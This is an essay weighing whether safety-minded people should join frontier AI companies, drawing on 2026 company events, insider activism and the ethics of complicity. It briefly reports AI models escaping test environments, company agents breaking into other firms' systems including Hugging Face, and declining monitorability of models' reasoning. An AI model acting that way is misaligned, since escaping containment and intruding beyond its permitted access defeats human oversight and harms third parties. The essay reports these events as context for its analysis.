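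Amodei still offers a condition for stopping. He believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This commitment is much weaker than the one in the 2023 policy, because it applies only if the company's leaders stop believing that AI can be built safely. The 2023 pledge applied as soon as safeguards fell behind a written standard, which outsiders could check to some extent.

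### Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and rose to lead a research infrastructure team. Zarkesh resigned in late summer 2026, partly because of a loss of confidence that "the world was better off because Anthropic existed". *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how sincere people can talk themselves into racing, and does not accuse the company of cynicism.

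According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful) at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think that pushing towards recursive self-improvement was acceptable and even desirable. Zarkesh thinks competitive pressure also weakened the company's safety policies, and gives the removal of the pause pledge as an example.

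Much of this came from the company's belief in its own goodness. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks like an altruistic duty, and any precaution that might make it lose the lead starts to look immoral. Zarkesh was disturbed that the company needed such a strong case before it would risk falling behind. In the entry example, the same reasoning could gradually raise a newcomer's own risk from 10% towards 20% while its staff remained sure that they were the careful ones.

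The same belief gives people a reason to distrust their rivals. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its unwillingness to let others lead. The better it thinks of Altman and OpenAI, the harder its own acceleration is to defend, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. Zarkesh also noticed this bias at a personal level. People who have built their identity on altruism find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm, and Zarkesh saw the full extent of this bias only after leaving. In the race model, such a company would increase both the number of teams and the hostility between them.

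Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, described similar reasoning. In a post on X reported by The Straits Times, he wrote that the company's people are "locked in a race" and believe they must act responsibly themselves because no one else will. The two former employees may both be biased, since people who resign on principle also want to feel that they chose well. Their accounts are better evidence of how staff reason than of the company's net effect on the world.

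Zarkesh believes that, on balance, Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself, pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and helping Chinese developers, who can train their models on Claude's outputs. The letter contains no estimate of how much time was lost. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with valuable safety research, useful precedents for openness and some real sacrifices, and argues that the company could now do a great deal of good if it learned to trust its competitors.

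### Acceleration as the main product

Critics on the forums where safety-minded people discuss their careers go further than Zarkesh. They tell engineers not to join any frontier company, on the grounds that it mainly speeds up AI development, and this objection applies equally to founding one. They add that much of a company's safety work helps to sell the next model or to excuse building it. The most reckless company sets the pace, and a more careful one has to keep up or lose its investors, so its leaders could not pause for long even if their safety team advised them to stop.

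The best reply is that whoever builds advanced AI has to try to align it, and needs people who know how. Outside researchers may find the methods, but someone inside has to apply them to the real system, often under time pressure. If failure would kill all of the world's eight billion people, raising the chance of success from just 20% to 20.01% would save 800,000 lives on average.

Critics answer that a company's engineers could apply published methods without a dedicated safety team, and that the gain disappears if the company's work also shortens the time available for finding those methods. A loss of 0.01 points elsewhere would cancel the gain. The argument they are answering explains why existing companies such as OpenAI or Google should employ people who can align a model, but not why another company was needed to train one.

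Recent data confirm that the field has sped up but don't show who caused it. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since 2022. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Pressure from Anthropic may have contributed. Amodei attributes the industry's acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to help build its successors, which might have happened even without his company.

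### What the companies offered in autumn 2026

Anthropic then delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, though the critics had thought it could not risk such a delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment, and better security for its model weights (the files that make up a trained model), before going on. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on stronger models to alignment and related projects.

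This delay is close to what the abandoned pledge would have required, since Anthropic held back because its safeguards fell short of the standard it wanted. But the company itself chose when to pause and for how long. The financial cost is also hard to see. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that investors had bought $81 billion of the company's shares less than two weeks earlier, and that the price rose on the news. If investors reward caution, that helps the "Race to the Top", but it makes the delay weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a heavy loss.

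Some of the other measures are easier for outsiders to check. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees', so that they can report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. It had begun working with them by the end of November. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. This wait is short, but it interrupts the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next.

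Amodei also wants rules that apply to his rivals. His September plan had three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, agreement between companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

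Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal within hours. Its two principles, as quoted in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), are "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and proof of sufficient safeguards before progress beyond each threshold. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thinks this amounts to no limits at all. The proposal is vaguer than Amodei's. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying a TechCrunch report, noted in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026) that it did not explain how anyone would enforce the limits or mention a role for government. Altman and Brockman argued that shared standards would stop cautious companies from losing ground to careless ones.

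The timing of OpenAI's essay weakens the case for counting it as a success for the "Race to the Top". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already paused some of its frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Altman had also discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting, which *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported the day before Axios covered Amodei's first essay. Frightening incidents, resignations and public pressure were pushing both companies in the same direction.

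OpenAI also took the first step towards a shared measure of progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss figures so that companies could agree on limits to stay within until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. He accepted that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Zarkesh called the disclosure an olive branch and worried that Anthropic would find perfectly reasonable objections to any measure that might make it lose its position.

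Anthropic answered on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's own loss curve in return and listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. One is that loss does not capture the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Commercial interest need not explain these objections, because outsiders had raised similar ones. Two days earlier, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) had concluded that a limit on loss would be good but not as good as other proposals, partly because companies could game it.

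In the race model, sharing such figures can increase the danger by showing a leader how close its rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes trust harder, and companies cannot keep to a common limit unless they can tell how far along each of them is. The exchange is also one of the clearest cases of a frontier company responding to a rival's openness with its own. OpenAI, the company Anthropic's founders had left, shared its figures first.

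## What insiders have been able to change

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition by employees of rival AI companies, four months before he published OpenAI's loss figures. The petition may have encouraged him to publish, but in his role he might have done so anyway. Most claims about what insiders have achieved raise the same doubt. To test such a claim, it helps to know what the insiders wanted, what happened, and what would probably have happened without them.

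### Five means of influence

Insiders can make a project safer most directly by testing models, finding out why they misbehave and building safeguards. They can also inform the project's leaders, who may not know what their own systems do. A few insiders have formal authority, such as a vote on the board. Staff without authority can threaten to leave together, and any insider can disclose what they know to the public, a regulator or a court.

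Safety work and advice make a difference only if the leaders act on them. People with formal authority can overrule unwilling leaders, but only if the staff go along with the decision. A threat to leave has more influence the more the company would lose if people carried it out. Disclosure works only if someone outside the company is able and willing to respond.

Good safety work is hard to see from outside because it often stops problems before they reach the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) mentions one visible case, in which OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 after finding that it was unreliable and often ignored instructions. Employees had to discover this and convince the executives that it mattered. But customers also want a model that follows instructions, so a company unconcerned about catastrophe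 might have made the same decision.

Research on monitorability is a better test, because acting on it could require the company to give something up. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning to deceive them. Models could also be designed to reason in a form that nobody could read. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, three former OpenAI safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describe work at the company on why the reasoning of its Astra models had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's leaders know about the problem, but leaders can agree with a warning without changing what they build. Pachocki has publicly called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", and according to the three researchers, it was still getting worse in October 2026.

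### The ethics board that Google promised DeepMind

DeepMind, the London AI company that Demis Hassabis co-founded, secured a promise of oversight when Google bought it for $600 million in January 2014. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported that Google had agreed to set up a board to guard against abuse of the technology. As the headline suggests, Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind, which put its founders in a good position to set conditions.

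The public learned of the board only through that leak. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that it existed and presented it as an effort to "lead the way" on ethics. But three years after the sale, the company still refused to tell The Guardian who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. A secret board may have power, but outsiders can't tell if the company ignores it.

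DeepMind's managers also spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure for their most sensitive research. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Hassabis told staff on a video call. He added that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work (Fudzilla, 2021). The board included Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google, and DeepMind's chief operating officer was about to join it.

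Google would probably have set up some such review even without the 2014 promise. By 2021, public disputes with its researchers had given it other reasons to do so, and it was planning to double the size of its AI ethics team. The founders seem to have gained little else. They had the most bargaining power before they signed the sale. Afterwards Google owned the company and paid for its research, so the founders needed Google's consent to become independent.

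Money had limited their choices even earlier. The investor Peter Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind first raised, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a feature on the struggle for control of the company. In 2009 Thiel had said his biggest fear for the future was that the Singularity, when machine intelligence surpasses our own, would take too long to arrive.

### Altman's email and the "second key"

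Google's lead in AI also helped to prompt the founding of OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start its own project. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

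The email goes straight from the inevitability premise to the question of who should lead, without giving any reason to expect the new developer to be safer than Google. That reason had to come from how the new organisation was run, which the founders discussed at some length. An early plan in the trial exhibits proposed a safety board to act as a "second key" for any dangerous release, with Musk as one of its first two members. In November 2015, in an email that OpenAI has published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity". The researchers' employment contracts were to mention the rule. Musk called governance critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

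Seven years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made the company famous and set off a rush of competition. Helen Toner, then a director, has said that the board learned of the release on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). ChatGPT may not have been dangerous enough to need approval under the 2015 plan, but directors cannot judge whether a product is that dangerous if they do not know about its release.

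### A board seat and $30 million

Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of AI safety research, tried to influence OpenAI through a grant. In March 2017 it recommended giving $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

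The funder reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also wrote that it would judge the partnership by whether it had made "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" and whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing the risk.

Within weeks, Benjamin Ross Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that OpenAI did not need the money and was instead getting validation from the support of a respected safety funder. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If the argument is right, Karnofsky's presence could have helped OpenAI recruit and raise money even if he lost every vote.

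Karnofsky was one of the four remaining directors OpenAI listed when Musk left in 2018. The following year OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Defenders of the grant credit him with keeping safety and governance on the agenda, but they concede that any one director's effect is hard to show. He may have improved decisions he could not prevent, but nobody has publicly pointed to a clear example that meets the funder's own first test.

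OpenAI would almost certainly have carried on without the grant. The money's most lasting effect may have been on who sat on the board. Karnofsky gave up his seat in 2021, and Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, became a director that year. She later voted to dismiss Altman. Other people could have recruited her just as easily, so only part of the credit or blame belongs to the grant.

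Open Philanthropy also disclosed its close ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the funder and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Such relationships can help a director get honest information, but they also make it harder to judge the organisation strictly and to convince others that the judgement was strict.

### The removal of Altman

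The board of OpenAI's non-profit had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and used it on 17 November 2023. Four directors, including Toner and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

Insiders had supplied some of the evidence. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, that the magazine's reporters called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some directors found them convincing. Up to that point, employees had informed the board and the board had acted, much as the system's designers might have hoped.

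The board's decision to remove Altman collapsed in five days. Hundreds of employees sided with him over the weekend (Abrams and Williams, 2023, *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership*). More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman came back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

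The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make the staff work for his replacement. Staff had several reasons to want him back. Many were loyal to him, a planned sale of employees' shares was in doubt, and the board explained very little. Toner gave her fullest public account six months later, too late to persuade anyone whose decision had mattered. If the directors had published their evidence on the first day, some of the staff might have hesitated, though no one can know whether enough would have.

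If the board had done nothing, Altman would have stayed and his critics would have kept their seats. By their own aims, the directors ended up worse off for acting, but they did alert outsiders, including 80,000 Hours.

It was also the most effective threat to resign that the AI industry has seen, and employees made it to defend the chief executive against directors who were supposed to guard the company's mission. *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that even after the employees won, experts warned that OpenAI might lose talented staff. Employees who can ruin a company by leaving have great power over it, but they will not necessarily use that power for safety.

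### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and paid for much of its early work, sued to enforce its founding promises, arguing that the company had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported that finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

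The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Time limits make a founding mission harder to enforce, because an organisation can drift from its mission over many years without an obvious date of breach. Musk was also poorly placed to defend OpenAI's mission, since he owned a competing AI company and stood to gain if OpenAI lost.

His lawsuit did bring a great deal to light. The 2015 emails about Google, the safety board and control of the new laboratory are much better evidence of what the founders intended than anything they have said since. But people cannot use this evidence to undo what OpenAI has become, and the verdict removed one obstacle to selling the company's shares to the public.

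### How staff changed OpenAI's politics

In 2026 researchers gained influence at OpenAI that the board had never managed to keep, because few people can do their work. Competition for the best researchers has driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people.

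One dispute concerned Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates for Congress who favour the AI industry. Super PACs are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. According to the group, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were going to give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Employees criticised this as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and in May they questioned OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, about it at a meeting.

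Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that on 1 June another executive, Jason Kwon, showed staff a draft blog post on the subject. In the published version, OpenAI said that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. Ten days after the post, Brockman told employees on Slack that he felt terrible the group had become such a distraction for them, and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that the message became public in September.

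The timing leaves some doubt about the cause. Leading the Future had expected the second payment by the end of March, so it was already late well before the meeting in May. Brockman may already have been hesitating, and he said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. Earlier complaints from staff could also explain the delay. Brockman's message suggests that employees' feelings weighed on him, so it is reasonable to think they at least settled the matter.

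In July some of the employees agreed to pool more than $200,000 for a rival group, the Guardrails Alliance. The payment Brockman withheld was about 125 times as big. Withholding it did not leave Leading the Future short of money, though, because the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had given it $50 million.

Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress passed national ones.

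OpenAI gives a different explanation for the change. A spokesperson told Curi that the company debates a lot internally, but that its policy ultimately follows from "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how fast that technology is advancing. This is plausible, since OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company's systems in July. The company's and employees' accounts are also more compatible than they seem, because the researchers who study the technology and tell executives what it is doing are often the same ones who want regulation.

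Political pressure from outside the company pushed in the same direction. Voters had turned against the industry, and executives, who expected some regulation whatever they did, were trying to shape it. OpenAI would probably have supported some state law by the end of 2026 even without pressure from its employees. The employees may have led it to act earlier, or to support stronger bills than it would have chosen.

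Their influence caused problems for their companies in Washington. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. People concerned about safety might welcome a company's weaker lobbying, but they would be less pleased if officials stopped believing the company when it asked for stricter rules.

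### A petition across rival companies

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in late July with 1,134 names, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and more people signed later. The signers warn that automated AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control the results. Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

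OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) contrasts this with the 2023 call for a pause promoted by Musk, which none of the key people at the leading companies joined and which led to nothing. Anthropic's chief executive, several of its co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the new petition. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published his opposition on the same day. The petition gained the leaders' support partly because it asked for much less than the 2023 letter.

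Chief executives were among the signatories, so the petition is hard to describe as pressure from below. Leaders were also already moving in this direction. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the week before, and Altman called the attack the first safety incident he had felt physically. Two weeks earlier, Hassabis had proposed an American-led international body with the power to slow the industry. Both companies might have issued similar statements even if none of their staff had signed.

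John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, hoped the signatures would create common knowledge that the companies might need to coordinate. A thousand researchers can each privately favour a slower pace while believing that their rivals would never agree, which is the trap in Katja Grace's two-player game. A public list of names at competing companies makes that belief harder to hold. But a signature does not bind an employer, so the list does not assure anyone that a rival will hold back.

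The government has not built the tools. At the end of September, technology executives signed a safety pledge at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it.

### Three dismissals

Employees had been asking for more freedom to speak since at least June 2024, when current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the dangers of AI, covered in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024). By September 2026 they had a good deal of that freedom. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

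Less than three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The company announced on 1 October that an investigation had found that three people had mishandled sensitive information. It later called this a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

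In their open letter of 8 October, the researchers answer the accusations. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The company was still writing its rules for such cooperation, and he says he followed them as they stood. Balesni was negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models monitorable. He told his managers what he was doing and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for that access to end. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about new model designs to the press.

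Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports the fired employees' view that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken. In their letter they are more careful, and mostly warn that the rules had changed without notice. OpenAI has a reasonable answer to the charge of punishing outspokenness. By the researchers' own count, 394 of its employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the company had endorsed the petition, so asking for a slower pace was not in itself a reason for dismissal. But an employer with a real complaint about how someone handled information can still be quicker to act on it when that person is a nuisance. The documents that might settle the matter are confidential. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes an internal memo and a public statement from the company,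 neither of which is a neutral finding.

Whoever was right, other employees who cannot tell which conversations with outside evaluators could get them fired will talk to evaluators less. The letter therefore asks OpenAI to publish clear rules for working with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. It is addressed to the company's own oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group.

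The dismissals also show the limits of having scarce skills. OpenAI had hired all three for knowledge that very few people have, and two of them had worked on its most serious safety incident. This gave them access to board members and executives, but the company was still willing to lose them.

### Cheap demands and expensive ones

Insiders' demands succeeded more often when the company could grant them cheaply.

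| What insiders wanted | What they relied on | What agreeing would cost the company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal independence for DeepMind's research | The founders' value to Google | Control of a business it had bought for $600 million | Google refused |
| A new chief executive at OpenAI | The board's legal authority | The loss of most of the staff | Altman returned in five days |
| No second political donation | Scarce skill | Nothing, since the money was Brockman's | Brockman agreed |
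| Support for state safety bills | Scarce skill, helped by public opinion | Some new duties, which rivals would share | OpenAI supported two |
| Tools to pace the whole industry | Signatures from rival companies | Nothing until someone builds the tools | Two companies endorsed the idea |
| Shared limits on designs that nobody can monitor | Expertise and the goodwill of executives | Possibly, a more capable model | No agreement by October 2026 |

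People with scarce skills achieved more than those who relied on money or the law. Open Philanthropy's $30 million secured a board seat, but OpenAI soon found investors who could offer far more. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and Musk was able to take his case to court, but neither got what they wanted. Researchers won concessions because the company could not easily do without them. This advantage may be temporary, since these companies are trying to automate research. Researchers also hold it more as a group than individually, as the three dismissals showed.

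Staff also changed what companies said about regulation much more than how fast they developed AI. In the year employees reversed OpenAI's position on state laws, its pretraining loss fell much faster than before. Anthropic probably employs a larger share of safety-minded people than any rival, but it still dropped its pledge to pause. The clearest slowdowns, OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's delay in November, came after models had escaped or attacked outside systems. Safety staff investigated those incidents and no doubt argued for caution, but they had done so before with less success.

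This may understate what they achieved, because a policy change can affect the pace of development later. If Congress passes the kind of mandatory rules that OpenAI now supports, the employees who pushed for them will have helped to slow every American company. Insiders have also supplied some of the ideas. By the researchers' account, Wang coined the term "pacing", which spread through the petition in July and appeared in the titles of Amodei's two essays that autumn. When frightened executives looked for something to propose, their staff had already worked out a plan that the companies could accept.

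### Why insiders and companies both give misleading accounts

People who have influence at a company are more likely to stay there, so neither current nor former staff are a representative sample. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 safety researchers have real influence, and that 2 of those 20 resign, along with 40 of the 80 who have none. Of the 58 who stay, 18 (31%) have influence, compared with only 2 (about 5%) of the 42 who leave. Someone who interviewed only current staff would overestimate the original share of 20%, while someone who interviewed only former staff would underestimate it.

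This would happen even if everyone described their experience honestly, and other factors add to the bias. Current employees often own shares, and they need to believe their work is useful to keep doing it. They also cannot easily see what would have happened without them. A researcher who argues for a delay and then gets one will naturally assume the argument caused it, though the executives may have been responding to a customer or a lawyer. People who resigned or lost their jobs tend to underestimate how much insiders can change.

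A company has reasons to understate or overstate its staff's influence. If OpenAI admitted that staff pressure had changed its policy, it would invite more pressure and look weak to the officials it negotiates with, so it prefers to credit its own findings. When recruiting, however, it benefits from a reputation for open debate. Campaigners aren't neutral either. The Guardrails Alliance attributed Brockman's change of mind to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, which is what its donors would want to hear.

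Emails and messages that people wrote before they knew how things would turn out are more reliable. Altman's 2015 emails describe a role for the board that can be compared with later events, and Brockman's Slack message records what he told employees months before any journalist asked him about it. But outsiders have seen these documents only through lawsuits and leaks, and the people who sue or leak choose what to release. The record is also most complete for open conflicts. If an engineer quietly persuaded a manager to run another month of tests, there is probably no court exhibit or leaked message that shows it.

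## When to refuse, stay or leave

A person might be sure that taking a job would make a dangerous project a little safer and still think that taking the job is wrong. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Smart and Williams (1973) took opposite sides on whether people should judge actions by their results alone. Bernard Williams's half contains a case that closely resembles the choice facing safety-minded people.

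### George and the weapons laboratory

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job, which supports them all, puts the family under strain. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The older chemist is not keen on them either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on whether or not George joins. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who has no scruples and would probably push the research harder. The older chemist admits that he wants George partly because this other man alarms him.

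Jonathan Glover's weapons scientist could say only that someone else would do the same harm. George can say that someone else would do more.

A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would tell George to accept the job. His family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams considers whether side effects could reverse this verdict, and doubts it. George might feel terrible about the work, but if taking the job has the best results, a consequentialist has to regard his guilt as a mistake and give it little weight. George is also too obscure for many people to follow his example. Williams adds that people accept weak claims about distant effects when those claims support the respectable answer. Two years later, Glover relied on such side effects to explain why the scientist in his own example might refuse.

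Williams objects on other grounds. He thinks people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, more than for what others do. Consequentialists make no such distinction. If George refuses a job that would have kept the rival out, they hold him responsible for the rival's extra weapons. Williams calls this negative responsibility. It makes George's career depend on the rival's ambitions, because his duty to work on weapons grows stronger the keener the rival is to make them.

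Opposition to these weapons may be one of George's commitments, Williams's word for the convictions and attachments around which people build their lives. Williams thinks it absurd to expect someone to set such a conviction aside whenever other people's plans change which action would have the best consequences. That person would no longer act from their own beliefs and would lose their integrity, in the literal sense of being whole. Williams concludes that the consequentialist answer is wrong in George's case.

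### Whether integrity is self-indulgent

The obvious reply is that George protects his integrity while strangers suffer the consequences. If the rival's extra work leads to a weapon that kills a thousand people, their families will not care much about George's integrity. Williams anticipated this charge of "self-indulgent squeamishness" and answered that it adds no fact George had overlooked. To accept it, George would have to treat his conviction as merely an unpleasant feeling, and only someone who already accepts consequentialism would see it that way.

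That still leaves open what George owes to the people who might die, a question Williams comes closer to in a second case. Jim, a traveller in South America, comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one, and the captives beg him to accept. Williams thinks the consequentialist is probably right that Jim should shoot, though he denies that this is obvious. So even Williams lets lives outweigh integrity in some cases. He suggests it may matter that Jim's captives are real people standing in front of him, unlike a weapon's future victims.

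An AI researcher's position has features of both cases. If the fears about AI are right, everyone alive is a potential victim, including the researcher's own family. But Jim knows that his shot will save nineteen people, while a researcher can only guess whether joining a company will save anyone. The researcher's commitments also matter, because someone who has devoted their life to preventing a catastrophe may be acting on that commitment by joining a safety team. Williams's objection applies more directly to someone who believes that nobody should build the technology but would spend every working day building it.

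Williams conceded that examples like his arbitrarily limit the choices. In his, George can only take the job or stay unemployed. Most people with an offer from an AI company could find other good work, so they can often refuse with far less hardship for their families.

### The lesser evil

Hannah Arendt distrusted the argument for taking part because of how people change after they accept it. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), she wrote about Germans who had kept their posts under the Nazis and later said they had stayed to prevent something worse. She observed that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". She thought the regime deliberately exploited this by getting officials used to one lesser evil after another. They accepted each new measure against the Jews because refusing might make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

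In her account, those who refused to take part asked whether they could live with themselves afterwards, and had no better theory of what their refusal would achieve. But she also thought that no such government could last if enough people withdrew their support, so private refusals could add up to a political force.

Arendt's warning about gradual steps applies to AI companies, even though they are nothing like a terror state. Nobody there wants the catastrophe, and staff can resign without fear for their lives. But Shaya Zarkesh's letter describes how Anthropic moved from doubts about making models more powerful to a belief that it should push ahead. An employee who accepted each step because the alternative seemed worse might never face a single decision big enough to make them resign. Someone who was right to join can therefore end up defending things that would once have appalled them.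 This does not make the lesser evil the wrong choice, and Arendt calls the weakness in the argument for it political.

### Degrees of complicity

Williams and Arendt say little about how to compare one job with another. Lepora and Goodin offer a way in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). By their definition, a person's blame for complicity, or knowingly contributing to a wrong that others commit, depends on four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the person is for their own contribution, how much they contributed, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose.

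*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of reading notes on their book, lists several ways to grade a person's contribution to a harm. A contribution counts for more if it is causally closer to the harm, as firing a rifle is compared with buying one. Its timing and whether the person could reverse it also matter. A person who makes the plan shares its purpose more fully than one who goes along with it.

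For AI, the possible wrong is exposing everyone to a serious risk of death without their agreement. Complicity is a concern only for people who think the companies do wrong by this. For them, the factors apply differently to two common jobs.

| Factor | Safety researcher | Researcher who makes models more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | High, since safety researchers know the danger well | High for those who share the fear, lower for those who honestly think the danger small |
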